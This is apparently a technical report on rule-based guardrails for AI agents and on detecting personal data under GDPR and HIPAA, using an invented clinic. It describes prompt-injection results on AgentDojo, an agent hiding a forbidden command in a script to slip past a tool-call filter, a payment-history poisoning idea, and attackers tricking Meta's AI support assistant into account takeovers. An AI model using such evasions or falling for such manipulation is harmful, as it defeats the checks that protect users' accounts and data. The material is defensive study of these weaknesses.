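Some errors appeared in both the compiler's rules and the hand-written ones. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but allows these customers to upgrade their cabin. Both sets of rules refused the upgrades, so comparing the two sets could not reveal the mistake. A model judge and the researchers found it by checking individual refusals against the full policy.

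The compiled rules also reduced task success much more in some jobs than in others. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, they cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, while task success without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. On its workplace-chat tasks, attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but task success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and links that the user had named, but chat work often involves ones that the agent finds by reading. Corners, the company where Yu and colleagues work, has released the rules but not the compiler, so outsiders cannot repeat the compilation.

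### How much of a policy rules can enforce

A compiler needs a policy precise enough to compile. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 49 stated no requirements at all. Another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Those 68 are 85% of the total. Seven stated requirements that someone could verify, and the remaining five were unclear.

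Hong and colleagues then examined three policies in detail. One came from τ²-Bench and one from CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant. The third was the model-written policy for MedAgentBench, the medical-records benchmark.

| Policy | Statements considered | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
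| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the 93 enforceable requirements. Checks on a tool call's arguments, including ownership checks, covered 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-Bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench.

The 74% needs more caution because it leaves out 100 of the 226 statements. Some of these only gave information, and others were requirements the model had invented for tools that did not exist. But some were requirements on the wider system, such as "No PII should be stored persistently", which were excluded because an agent cannot fulfil them through its own behaviour. The clinic would still have to meet such a requirement, probably through its database settings. Counting all 100 as failures would lower the share to 41%, which is too harsh because many of them required nothing.

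The model-written medical policy, the one closest to the clinic's work, had the lowest share of enforceable requirements. Without it, the overall share would rise to 86%. Ten of its 34 enforceable requirements needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug, so they never built those rules. Leaving these ten out lowers the overall share to 66%.

The three policies also came from narrow assistants and were mostly statements precise enough to verify. The 74% is therefore a reasonable guide for a company with a narrow agent and a carefully written policy, but it is probably too high for one whose policy is mostly goals.

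### Requirements that resist, and how to reword them

Four kinds of requirement resisted rules:

- **Style:** a medical assistant must stay neutral in tone.
- **No invented facts:** an airline agent may give only information that came from the user or a tool.
- **Procedure:** the agent must collect the customer's details before the trip's details, all within a conversation.
- **Common sense:** the agent may offer compensation only if the customer "explicitly" asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

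A filter can check some of these requirements if they are reworded. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking procedure between two agents, so that the one handling the trip starts only after the other has collected the customer's details. This is stricter than the original requirement and means rebuilding part of the system.

For compensation, they suggest a looser rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule wrongly blocks the tools when a customer writes "I want my money back", and it does not stop an agent from offering compensation in conversation without calling a tool. A button labelled "Request compensation" would probably work better, because the filter would then receive the customer's request as a structured field.

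How strict the wording should be depends on which error does more harm. A stricter rule makes sense for the clinic's patient exports, because nobody can recall a leaked file and staff can ask for an exception if the rule blocks a legitimate export. A looser rule might be better for appointment reminders, because wrongly blocking one could cause a patient to miss an infusion.

### Whether rules make agents less useful

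Rules could make an agent safer by stopping it from completing its tasks. To test for this, Hong and colleagues ran agents with the full policy in the prompt, first without rules and then with them.

| Test and model | Runs with a violation, without rules | Task success without rules | Task success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
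| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Only breaches of requirements that rules could enforce counted as violations, so the count with rules was zero by construction. Without rules, the share of runs with a violation rose to 62% when simulated users tried to trick the medical assistant, and to 78% when the assistant also had very general tools.

Task success rose in every row, but only the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. After reading the agents' runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that the rejection messages helped agents correct calls that would otherwise have ended the task wrongly.

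In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) examined this more closely on the airline tasks, where a tool will cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. As a result, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without an error message. They added four rules, which they call gates, for cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and reading a record before changing it.

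Task success with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26% of the tasks, up from 8%. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation rule. It fired 161 times, and every time the correct solution to the task also avoided the blocked call. The baggage rule fired 42 times and was right only twice. A company that looked only at the overall improvement would have kept the baggage rule, so it should check each rule's refusals separately.

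The rules did not help everywhere. In the shop tasks, the tools already reject most forbidden calls, and the success rate was 62.5% without the rules and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug in one rule also blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. On one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted solution.

Reddy and colleagues let a call through when a rule crashes. This avoids false blocks, but a bug in a rule can then switch off its protection. The clinic could accept this for appointment reminders, but `export_records` should stay blocked until someone fixes the rule.

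### Generic tools

A rule about refunds needs calls to a refund tool that it can check. If the agent has a shell or a tool that sends any web request, the refund is inside a command or a block of text. Hong and colleagues ran the medical assistant with two general web tools, then with eight tools that each did one job. Without any rules, the assistant broke the policy in 39% of ordinary runs with the general tools and 23% with the specific ones.

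A shell also lets an agent take actions that the filter cannot check. Suppose a rule forbids `git commit`, the command that saves a version of a program's code, until the tests have passed. The agent can write the command into a script, and when it later runs the script, the filter receives only the script's name.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moved the check into the operating system's kernel, which handles every program start, file write and network connection. In a test with 114 violations, it detected 77%, while three filters that checked tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The tool-call filters caught almost nothing when a harmless-looking command hid the forbidden act. The kernel checks slowed an agent's work by about 2%.

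ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 permitted runs, mostly because its rules were too broad. It doesn't inspect file contents, and a rule that matches the program `git` misses another program that does the same job.

The rules are also hard to write. Zheng and colleagues collected instructions for coding agents from 64 software projects. Of the policies that a system could check by observing files, programs or network traffic, only 26% included all the commands and paths a rule would need. "Run the full test suite", for example, doesn't include the command that runs it. The clinic can avoid most of these problems by not giving its assistant a shell or a general web tool.

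### Missing arguments and uncovered tools

A rule can also fail because the field it checks is missing. In an early version of the workplace-chat rules, Yu and colleagues' compiler applied a check on the `recipient` argument to tools that don't have one, including the tool that posts to a channel. The rule never fired for those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After the compiler switched to a rule that checked the right arguments, no attacks succeeded.

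A rule's wording determines what happens when a field is missing. "Block if the recipient is on the banned list" lets a call with no recipient through, while "block unless the recipient is on the approved list" stops it. Cedar likewise skips a `forbid` policy that causes an error by reading a missing field, and a `permit` may then allow the request. Rule authors should therefore prefer approved lists and require the necessary fields in the schema.

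Sometimes a rule is correct but leaves out a tool. With the compiled shop rules in force, 40 violations remained. Nine were changes to a customer's address that went through without confirmation because the confirmation rule did not list the tool that makes them. Another 21 fell under two policy clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

The `outside_recipient` rule would miss a new text-message tool at the clinic in the same way. A filter that blocks every tool that has no rule would catch the new tool on its first use. It would not catch a tool that has one rule but needs two, so someone should compare the full list of tools with the policy whenever either changes.

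### Stale state

Rules with memory can rely on facts that are no longer true. If an agent runs its tests, edits the code and then saves a version, it satisfies a rule that tests must come before a save, even though the tests ran on the old code. In ActPlane's rule language, a rule can require that the tests have passed since the last edit.

A confirmation may also cover only one attempt. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, a customer approved a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The filter blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the approval. Having to confirm again is annoying for the customer, but it prevents an agent from changing the details between attempts and relying on the earlier approval.

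An attacker may also be able to change the state a rule depends on. Yu and colleagues' banking rule allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. They point out that someone could become an approved recipient by sending the account a small unsolicited payment, which would put them in the history. They didn't test this attack, but in 8 of 288 other attacks the agent paid people already in the history, which the rule allowed.

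### The Instagram account takeovers

In June 2026, the press reported that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. According to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026), an attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account's owner and asked the assistant to link the attacker's own email address to the account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address and then offered a password reset. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) gives a similar account. Meta says it has fixed the flaw.

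The reports differ on how many accounts were affected and whether two-factor authentication protected them. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) gives Meta's figure of 20,225 "potentially compromised" accounts, and Fadilpašić's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) also puts the number above 20,000. A New York Times headline that Hong and colleagues cite puts the number of accounts "attacked" at more than 34,000, which may include failed attempts. Whittaker writes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) that the flaw affected accounts without two-factor authentication, but researchers quoted by Engadget believed it also worked on accounts that had it.

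An ownership check would have stopped the reported method, but the simplest version would not have been enough. The clinic's `own_file` compares a request with the user's login, and someone who has lost access to an account cannot log in. The check therefore has to use something the owner had before the conversation began. With invented tool names, it could look like this:

```
RULE link_new_email
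  IF   tool = "link_email"
  AND  the user has not entered a code sent to an older contact
  THEN escalate to a person

RULE reset_to_old_contact
  IF   tool = "send_reset_link"
  AND  arguments.to was not on the account before this session
  THEN escalate to a person
```

In the reported attacks, the code proved only that the attacker controlled the new mailbox, so the `link_new_email` rule requires a code from an old one. The second rule is a backup in case the new address gets onto the account some other way. It must ignore addresses added during the session, because otherwise it would have accepted the attacker's address as soon as the assistant linked it.

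Tech Times reports that the support system skipped email verification for six weeks. This suggests that the main fault was a missing check in the software, and that a better-behaved model would not have reliably replaced that check. An attacker who already controls the owner's old mailbox would still pass both rules. An owner who has lost every old contact would have to convince a support worker, and an attacker could try to deceive that worker too.

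## Deciding what counts as personal data

The rules so far compared amounts, addresses and roles, which sit in separate fields of the action record. A rule about personal data also needs a detector to mark that data in a message or a file, and whoever builds the detector has to decide what it should look for. The GDPR's test is whether someone could realistically work out who the information is about, whereas HIPAA lists 18 types of identifier to remove and offers an alternative that relies on an expert's judgement.

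### The GDPR's test

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, which defines personal data, someone is identifiable if others can identify them directly or indirectly, for example from a name, an identification number, location data or details of their health, finances or social life. Under Recital 26, an explanatory note at the front of the regulation, deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering every means, including singling them out, that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

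*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), split this test into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical file relates to the patient through its content. Taxi location data that a company collects to plan routes can relate to the drivers through its effect, because it also shows when they take breaks.

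Identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, in a way that allows them to be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, several people on a street wear black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so mentioning both details identifies that person. At the invented clinic, "the woman who is away every Thursday" would identify Dana Reyes to her employer, and a detector that looks for names would miss it.

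Data can be anonymous even if some risk of identification remains, as long as that risk is insignificant in practice. No number defines "insignificant". The risk depends on what the recipient already knows and could find out, and the action record contains neither.

### Data that is personal for one holder and not another

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The website operators couldn't match an address to a person, but the visitor's internet provider could. In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the address was personal data for the website operator if the operator had a legal way to get the provider's information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. A means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate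 time, money and effort.

*EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025) concerned data that had already gone to someone else. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced the authors' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the case, summarises three findings:

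- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Coded data is not personal data for everyone in all cases, because the code may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone.
- The agency's duty to tell people who would receive their comments depended on whether it could identify them when it collected the comments, so Deloitte's position made no difference.

The judgment applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically, so the reasoning applies to both.

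The clinic can look up patient `P-1043` in its own database, so that number is personal data for the clinic even in a file without names. Whether it is also personal data for a recipient depends partly on the recipient's role. In an EDPB example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts are personal data for the institute if it could identify the patients itself. But an agency that analyses customer records on a retailer's behalf has to treat them as personal data because the retailer can identify the customers. A billing firm that works for the clinic likewise has to treat `P-1043` as personal data.

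Working this out for every call would be impractical, but a person can do it once for each regular recipient and record the result in a table. The EDPB also describes a simplified approach that ignores differences in what holders know and can do. This approach will sometimes treat anonymous data as personal, so a filter that uses it produces more false blocks but fewer misses, which is probably the right tradeoff for a clinic.

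### Health data without a diagnosis

The GDPR protects health data more strictly than most personal data, and the category is broad. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024), a competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon over his handling of the order data. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines, which only pharmacies could sell but which needed no prescription. The Court held that this was health data because an order allows conclusions about the customer's health. Some people buy medicine for others, but it was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer.

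The same reasoning applies outside medicine. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* describes a 2025 ruling in which a Norwegian appeal court held that data showing only that someone uses Grindr, a dating app mainly for gay and bisexual men, falls into the GDPR's specially protected categories.

A search for medical words would miss data like this, as it would miss the cancer clinic's email about Dana Reyes's Thursdays. The clinic could instead treat everything that `lookup_patient` returns as health data. That rule doesn't need a list of medical words, but it also covers harmless details such as a patient's preferred language.

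### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 4(1) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, and it would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a potential recipient could identify them. The European Law Blog gives the example of an advertising company that holds a device identifier and a record of visits to a gay bar and a sexual-health clinic. The company may not know the person's name, but it can track them, and another company may be able to supply the name. Under the proposal, the advertising company could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

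The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected this amendment and kept the existing definition in its October 2026 negotiating position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position also adds a new Article 25a on when coded data is personal, which Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reads as consistent with *EDPS v SRB*. But The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on criticism from the privacy group noyb, reports that user IDs, internet addresses and social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR.

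The law has not changed so far. In late November 2026, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported in its *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* that negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, opposes changing the definition, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026). Anyone building a detector now should follow the current definition and keep the treatment of codes easy to change.

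### HIPAA's two routes

Health information stops being PHI once an organisation de-identifies it in one of the two ways HIPAA's regulations provide. One of these, Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 types of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The table shows which of these types a filter can find in text by matching a pattern, such as nine digits in a certain format.

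| Identifier type | Can a pattern find it? |
|---|---|
| Names | No, they have no fixed format |
| Places smaller than a state, including most ZIP codes | Partly: ZIP codes, but not place names |
| Dates other than the year, and ages over 89 | Partly: "03/12/2026", but not "the day after her birthday" |
| Telephone numbers | Yes, in standard formats |
| Fax numbers | Yes, in standard formats |
| Email addresses | Yes |
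| Social security numbers | Yes |
| Medical record numbers | Partly: if the clinic supplies the format |
| Health plan numbers | Partly: each insurer has its own format |
| Account numbers | Partly: many other numbers look the same |
| Certificate and licence numbers | Partly: formats vary by issuer |
| Vehicle identifiers, including number plates | Partly: plate formats vary by state |
| Device identifiers and serial numbers | Partly: formats vary by manufacturer |
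| Web addresses | Yes |
| IP addresses | Yes |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints | No |
| Full-face photographs and similar images | No |
| Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | No, it can take any form |

Patterns work well for six of the types, partly for eight and not at all for four. Two of the eight have exceptions. Once code has found the data, it can apply these exceptions exactly. An organisation may keep the year of a date, and it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover.

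The last type is a catch-all whose contents depend on the organisation. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. The notes contained hospital abbreviations, building names and four-digit pager numbers, which the researchers argue HIPAA also covers. Their argument is weaker for the name of a large hospital, which thousands of patients share, than for that of a small specialist unit. When they named such local identifiers in a language model's instructions, the number it missed fell from 61 to 13, so the clinic should write its own list.

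Removing all 18 types of identifier isn't enough if the organisation has "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient. Suppose the clinic's reply to the employer says only "The patient needs a day each week to recover from her infusion." That contains none of the identifiers, but the clinic knows which patient the employer asked about. A detector that checks only the reply would pass it.

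In its guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. One example is knowing that a record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Knowing that researchers have re-identified people in other datasets isn't enough.

The alternative to Safe Harbor is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must conclude that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. HIPAA sets no number for "very small". An expert may, for example, approve data that keeps exact dates that Safe Harbor would remove.

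A fixed rule can't replace the expert, but it can enforce the expert's conditions. If the expert approves an export of birth year, sex and diagnosis to one university, the filter can block exports that add a column or go to anyone else.

Data de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method may still be personal data under the GDPR. It can include a patient's birth year, sex, three-digit ZIP code and diagnosis, which together may single someone out.

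### Quasi-identifiers

A quasi-identifier is a detail that names nobody alone but can single out a person in combination with others. Suppose the invented clinic has 40,000 patients, spread evenly over 80 birth years, two sexes and 20 postcode areas. The average number of patients who share a combination is

$$\frac{40{,}000}{80 \times 2 \times 20} = 12.5$$

Someone who knows a patient's birth year, sex and area therefore still has about 12 people to choose from. A diagnosis that one patient in 1,000 has would apply to only 40 patients. With 3,200 combinations of birth year, sex and area, the chance that any of the other 39 shares a given patient's combination is about 39 in 3,200, or 1.2%. Adding the diagnosis therefore makes nearly 99% of those 40 patients unique.

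Real patients aren't spread evenly. A 97-year-old man may be the only one in his area, which makes him unique even without a diagnosis. If a disease mostly affects one age group, fewer of its patients would be unique than the calculation suggests.

Code can count exactly how many people share each combination of values. The EDPB's draft includes a criterion called No Record Isolation, which a dataset meets if no combination belongs to only one person. The clinic could be stricter and require at least ten people per combination, which is called k-anonymity with k = 10. The check has to run inside `export_records` or in a hook after it, where the rows are available, and it should count only the rows in the export. An export of 50 patients would probably fail, even if each had a dozen matches in the clinic's full database.

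A unique combination doesn't automatically make a dataset personal data, but the EDPB then requires further analysis. A dataset can pass the count and still disclose information about individuals. If all 12 women in one group have the same disease, anyone who knows that a woman belongs to the group learns her diagnosis. The No Linkage criterion covers matches with other datasets, and the No Inference criterion covers conclusions about individuals. Both can depend on information outside the export, so counting its rows can't establish whether they are met.

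Published hospital data can reveal who the patients are, even without their names. Palacios and colleagues cite an earlier study of discharge records from Washington State, which listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no patient names or addresses. The study matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to a single record each.

### Re-identification by language models

Language models can now do similar matching with free text. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2025) removed identifiers from hospital notes with three tools, then used a language model to work out which patient each note belonged to. The model still re-identified 9% of the notes redacted by the most effective tool.

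In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific publications. Some of these links identified the interviewee, and others only a group of authors. The sample is small, and scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work.

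*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports larger tests. One matched accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and others matched separate pieces of Reddit users' activity. When 90% of the proposed matches were correct, the language-model methods found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none. The true matches in the LinkedIn test were known because users had linked their own accounts, and people who try to stay anonymous may be harder to find.

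These rates come from different tasks, so they are weak evidence of the clinic's own risk. They still matter for the GDPR's test, which depends partly on the available technology. Text that was anonymous when matching took an investigator several hours may become personal data once a cheap program can do the matching. For this reason, the EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, and a detector's list of targets needs regular review too.

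### Harmless disclosures that add up

Suppose the clinic adds a tool, `send_fields`, that sends a researcher selected facts about a patient, identified by a code instead of a name. Each day for four days, the researcher asks for one more fact about the same patient.

| Day | New fact | Patients who match all the facts so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Born in 1958 | 500 |
| Tuesday | Female | 250 |
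| Wednesday | Lives in postcode area 7 | about 12 |
| Thursday | Has a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 | almost certainly 1 |

None of these facts would identify her on its own, and a rule that checked each message separately would allow all four. The EDPB defines a record as all the values in the data known to relate to the same individual. By that definition, the researcher has one record with four values on Thursday, no matter how many messages they arrived in.

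A rule with memory can add them up:

```
RULE too_few_matches
  IF   tool = "send_fields"
  AND  fewer than 10 patients match the new values together with
       all values already sent to arguments.to about this patient
  THEN escalate to the privacy officer
```

The clinic's software gives the rule the number of matching patients in its database. The rule allows the first three messages and stops the fourth. Its record of past disclosures can't reset every day, as the refund cap's does, because the researcher will still have the birth year next month. The clinic therefore has to keep a long-term log of what it disclosed about whom, and that log is itself personal data.

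A refusal can disclose something, as with the stranger who asked about Dana Reyes's appointment. If the researcher asks for the diagnosis on Wednesday, when 250 patients still match, the rule allows a common condition such as high blood pressure but blocks a rare one, so the researcher can infer from a refusal that the patient has something rare. The clinic can avoid this by choosing which columns to send instead of checking each value. It could send birth year, sex and area for any patient and never send the diagnosis, so a refusal would be the same for everyone. This is less useful for research but simpler to enforce.

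The log covers only what the filter can record. It misses a fact in the body of an email unless a detector extracts it, and it misses anything a nurse may have mentioned on the phone. Two researchers could also each ask for half of the facts and combine them later. The clinic can treat all addresses at one university as a single recipient, but it can't track what people at different universities send each other. It also doesn't know what a recipient already knew. Dana Reyes's employer knows who is away on Thursdays, so being told that the Thursday patient is having infusions is enough to identify her.

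Totals can also reveal personal data when combined. Suppose the clinic answers only statistical questions whose answers cover at least ten patients. A manager at Northgate, the employer, asks how many patients have the rare disease and learns that 40 do. The manager then asks how many of those patients do not work at Northgate, and the answer is 39. Both answers comply with the rule, but together they show that exactly one patient with the disease works at Northgate.

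A rule could compare each new question with the earlier ones and catch this pair, but the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with more questions that checking them all becomes impractical. Differential privacy avoids that check by adding random noise to every answer and counting each answer against a fixed privacy budget. The filter then needs only a counter, and it refuses further questions once the budget runs out. The noise makes the answers less accurate, which is acceptable for research statistics but not for an email that has to give a patient her exact appointment time.

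## Detecting personal data in text and tool arguments

Once the invented clinic has decided what counts as personal data, it needs a detector that can find that data in an email body or an export. Detection methods range from checking only the name of a database column, which takes the least computation, to giving the whole message to a language model, which takes the most. Most working detectors combine several methods.

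### Field names and database labels

If a column in the clinic's database is named `date_of_birth`, code can treat its values as birth dates without reading them. But a column called `ref` might hold social security numbers, and one called `notes` could hold anything. Someone at the clinic should therefore label each column in the database once, for example marking `diagnosis` as health data. A rule for `export_records` can then check the labels instead of the rows.

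These labels only cover structured fields. If the model copies a birth date from a patient's file into an email, the email's body has no label. The clinic can partly solve this by searching outgoing text for values it already holds, such as Dana Reyes's name, phone number and birth date. The open-source toolkit that Burkin (2026) describes in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* includes such a search, although his tests didn't use it because the notes came without patient records. The search takes little compute and matches values exactly, but it misses nicknames, misspellings and dates in an unexpected format.

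### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression describes a text format that code can search for. For example, `\b\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}\b` matches three digits, two digits and four digits with hyphens between them, the usual form of a US social security number. It also matches a part number in the same form, and it misses a social security number written with spaces instead of hyphens. Regular expressions also generally miss personal data that has been re-encoded.

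Patterns tend to flag identifiers correctly but miss many of them. In the children's cancer notes Palacios and colleagues studied, regular expressions alone detected 57% of the identifiers, and 96% of what they flagged was correct. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in those notes, which probably helped. On a set of nursing notes, the patterns in Burkin's toolkit found only 26% of the identifiers.

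Nearby words can help to interpret a match. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111". The number has the form of a payment card number, but the words before it show that it's something else. Many rule-based tools therefore require a word such as "card" or "payment" near the match.

Some numbers also contain a checksum, an arithmetic test that catches most typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn method. Starting from the right, code doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number passes if the total is divisible by 10. Here is the calculation for 1234 5678 9012 3456:

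| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The total is 64, so the number fails. It would pass if the last digit were 2, which would make the total 60. Whatever the other digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so one random number in ten passes. If the clinic's suppliers use random 16-digit order numbers, the check removes about 90% of the false matches.

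A checksum can also cause misses. A patient who mistypes one digit of a card number has still disclosed the other fifteen, but the number fails the check. Hsu and Berlin's detector therefore marks any number that the text presents as a card number and leaves the checksum to a later step. US social security numbers have no checksum.

### Dictionaries

A dictionary detector looks up each word in lists of first names, surnames, towns or hospitals. It doesn't rely on grammar or punctuation, so it works on hurried notes that other methods handle badly. But many names are also ordinary words, so it can mark words that identify no one. On the nursing notes, Philter, an open tool that combines dictionaries with patterns, found 91% of the identifiers, but only 7% of what it marked was an identifier.

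Local lists can make a large difference. A similar tool, deid, includes a list of hospitals, which according to Burkin raised the share of identifiers it found in the nursing notes by 11 percentage points. The clinic's list of local identifiers would be useful here too.

### Trained recognisers and language models

A trained entity recogniser is a model that has learned from labelled examples to mark names, addresses and other types of data. It uses the surrounding words, so it can mark "Will" in "Will called" and ignore it in "she will call". Some recognisers have a fixed list of types, such as the eight in OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Others, including the GLiNER family, take a list of types with each text, so the clinic could add "pager number" without retraining the model. These models are fast. On one graphics card, Hsu and Berlin measured median times from 20 milliseconds for their own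 small model to 174 milliseconds for Privacy Filter.

A general language model can follow a written description such as "anything about a person's health", so it could mark the word "infusion" in the clinic's email. However, it is slower. The model in Burkin's toolkit, which ran on a single workstation, took 0.4 seconds for a nursing note and 7.5 seconds for a hospital discharge summary. Language models sometimes invent or reword text, so the toolkit looks for each answer in the original note and discards any it can't find. If the clinic uses a model hosted by another company, it has to send that company the patient's data.

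### Microsoft Presidio

Presidio is an open-source toolkit, originally from Microsoft, that combines patterns with a trained recogniser. By default it uses patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and driving licences. To find people, places, and national, religious or political groups, it uses a general-purpose model from the spaCy library. Each result has a type, a position and a score, and users can add their own recognisers. In the clinic's email, Presidio would probably mark "Dana Reyes" as a person and "March" as a date.

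The choice of recognisers greatly affects how much text is marked wrongly. Burkin added a model trained on clinical notes to Presidio and ran it alongside his own patterns. With every recogniser switched on, only 5% of what the combination marked in the nursing notes was an identifier. When he switched off spaCy's model and the recognisers for web addresses and US licences, that figure rose to 55%, while the share of identifiers found fell only from 90% to 88%. Before relying on the default settings, the clinic should therefore test each recogniser separately on the clinic's own text.

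### Results from 2026

Benchmarks usually report recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of the personal data that the detector finds. Precision is the share of the marked text that really is personal data. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generated 13,427 documents in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal data, and ran five detectors on 1,000 of them. Their main score counts a detection as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the right text, while a stricter score requires the exact start and end. They also measured recall on the most sensitive types, including health, religion, sexual orientation and criminal records.

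| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match | Recall on the most sensitive types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio did worst on the data that would do the most harm if leaked. It also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, whereas the two language models found 78% and 84%. But generated text tends to state sensitive facts plainly, as in "Religion: Catholic", and Vats and colleagues warn that this may have helped the language models. Real disclosures can be as indirect as the clinic's remark that Dana is there every Thursday. Privacy Filter's score of 0.57 also overstates its performance, because much of the score came from broad labels for account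 and identity numbers. The filter still had difficulty detecting religion.

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combined ten public datasets and tested eight systems on 1,398 records. A detection counted only if its type and exact position were both correct. Presidio scored highest, with an F1 of 0.14. That score is weak evidence of how well these systems detect personal data, because 26% of the items to find were tags from company accounts, such as revenue and assets. The benchmark also labels height and eye colour as "person", and Presidio doesn't look for either. Presidio scored zero on IP addresses even though it has a pattern for them, so the test's set-up probably caused part of the low score.

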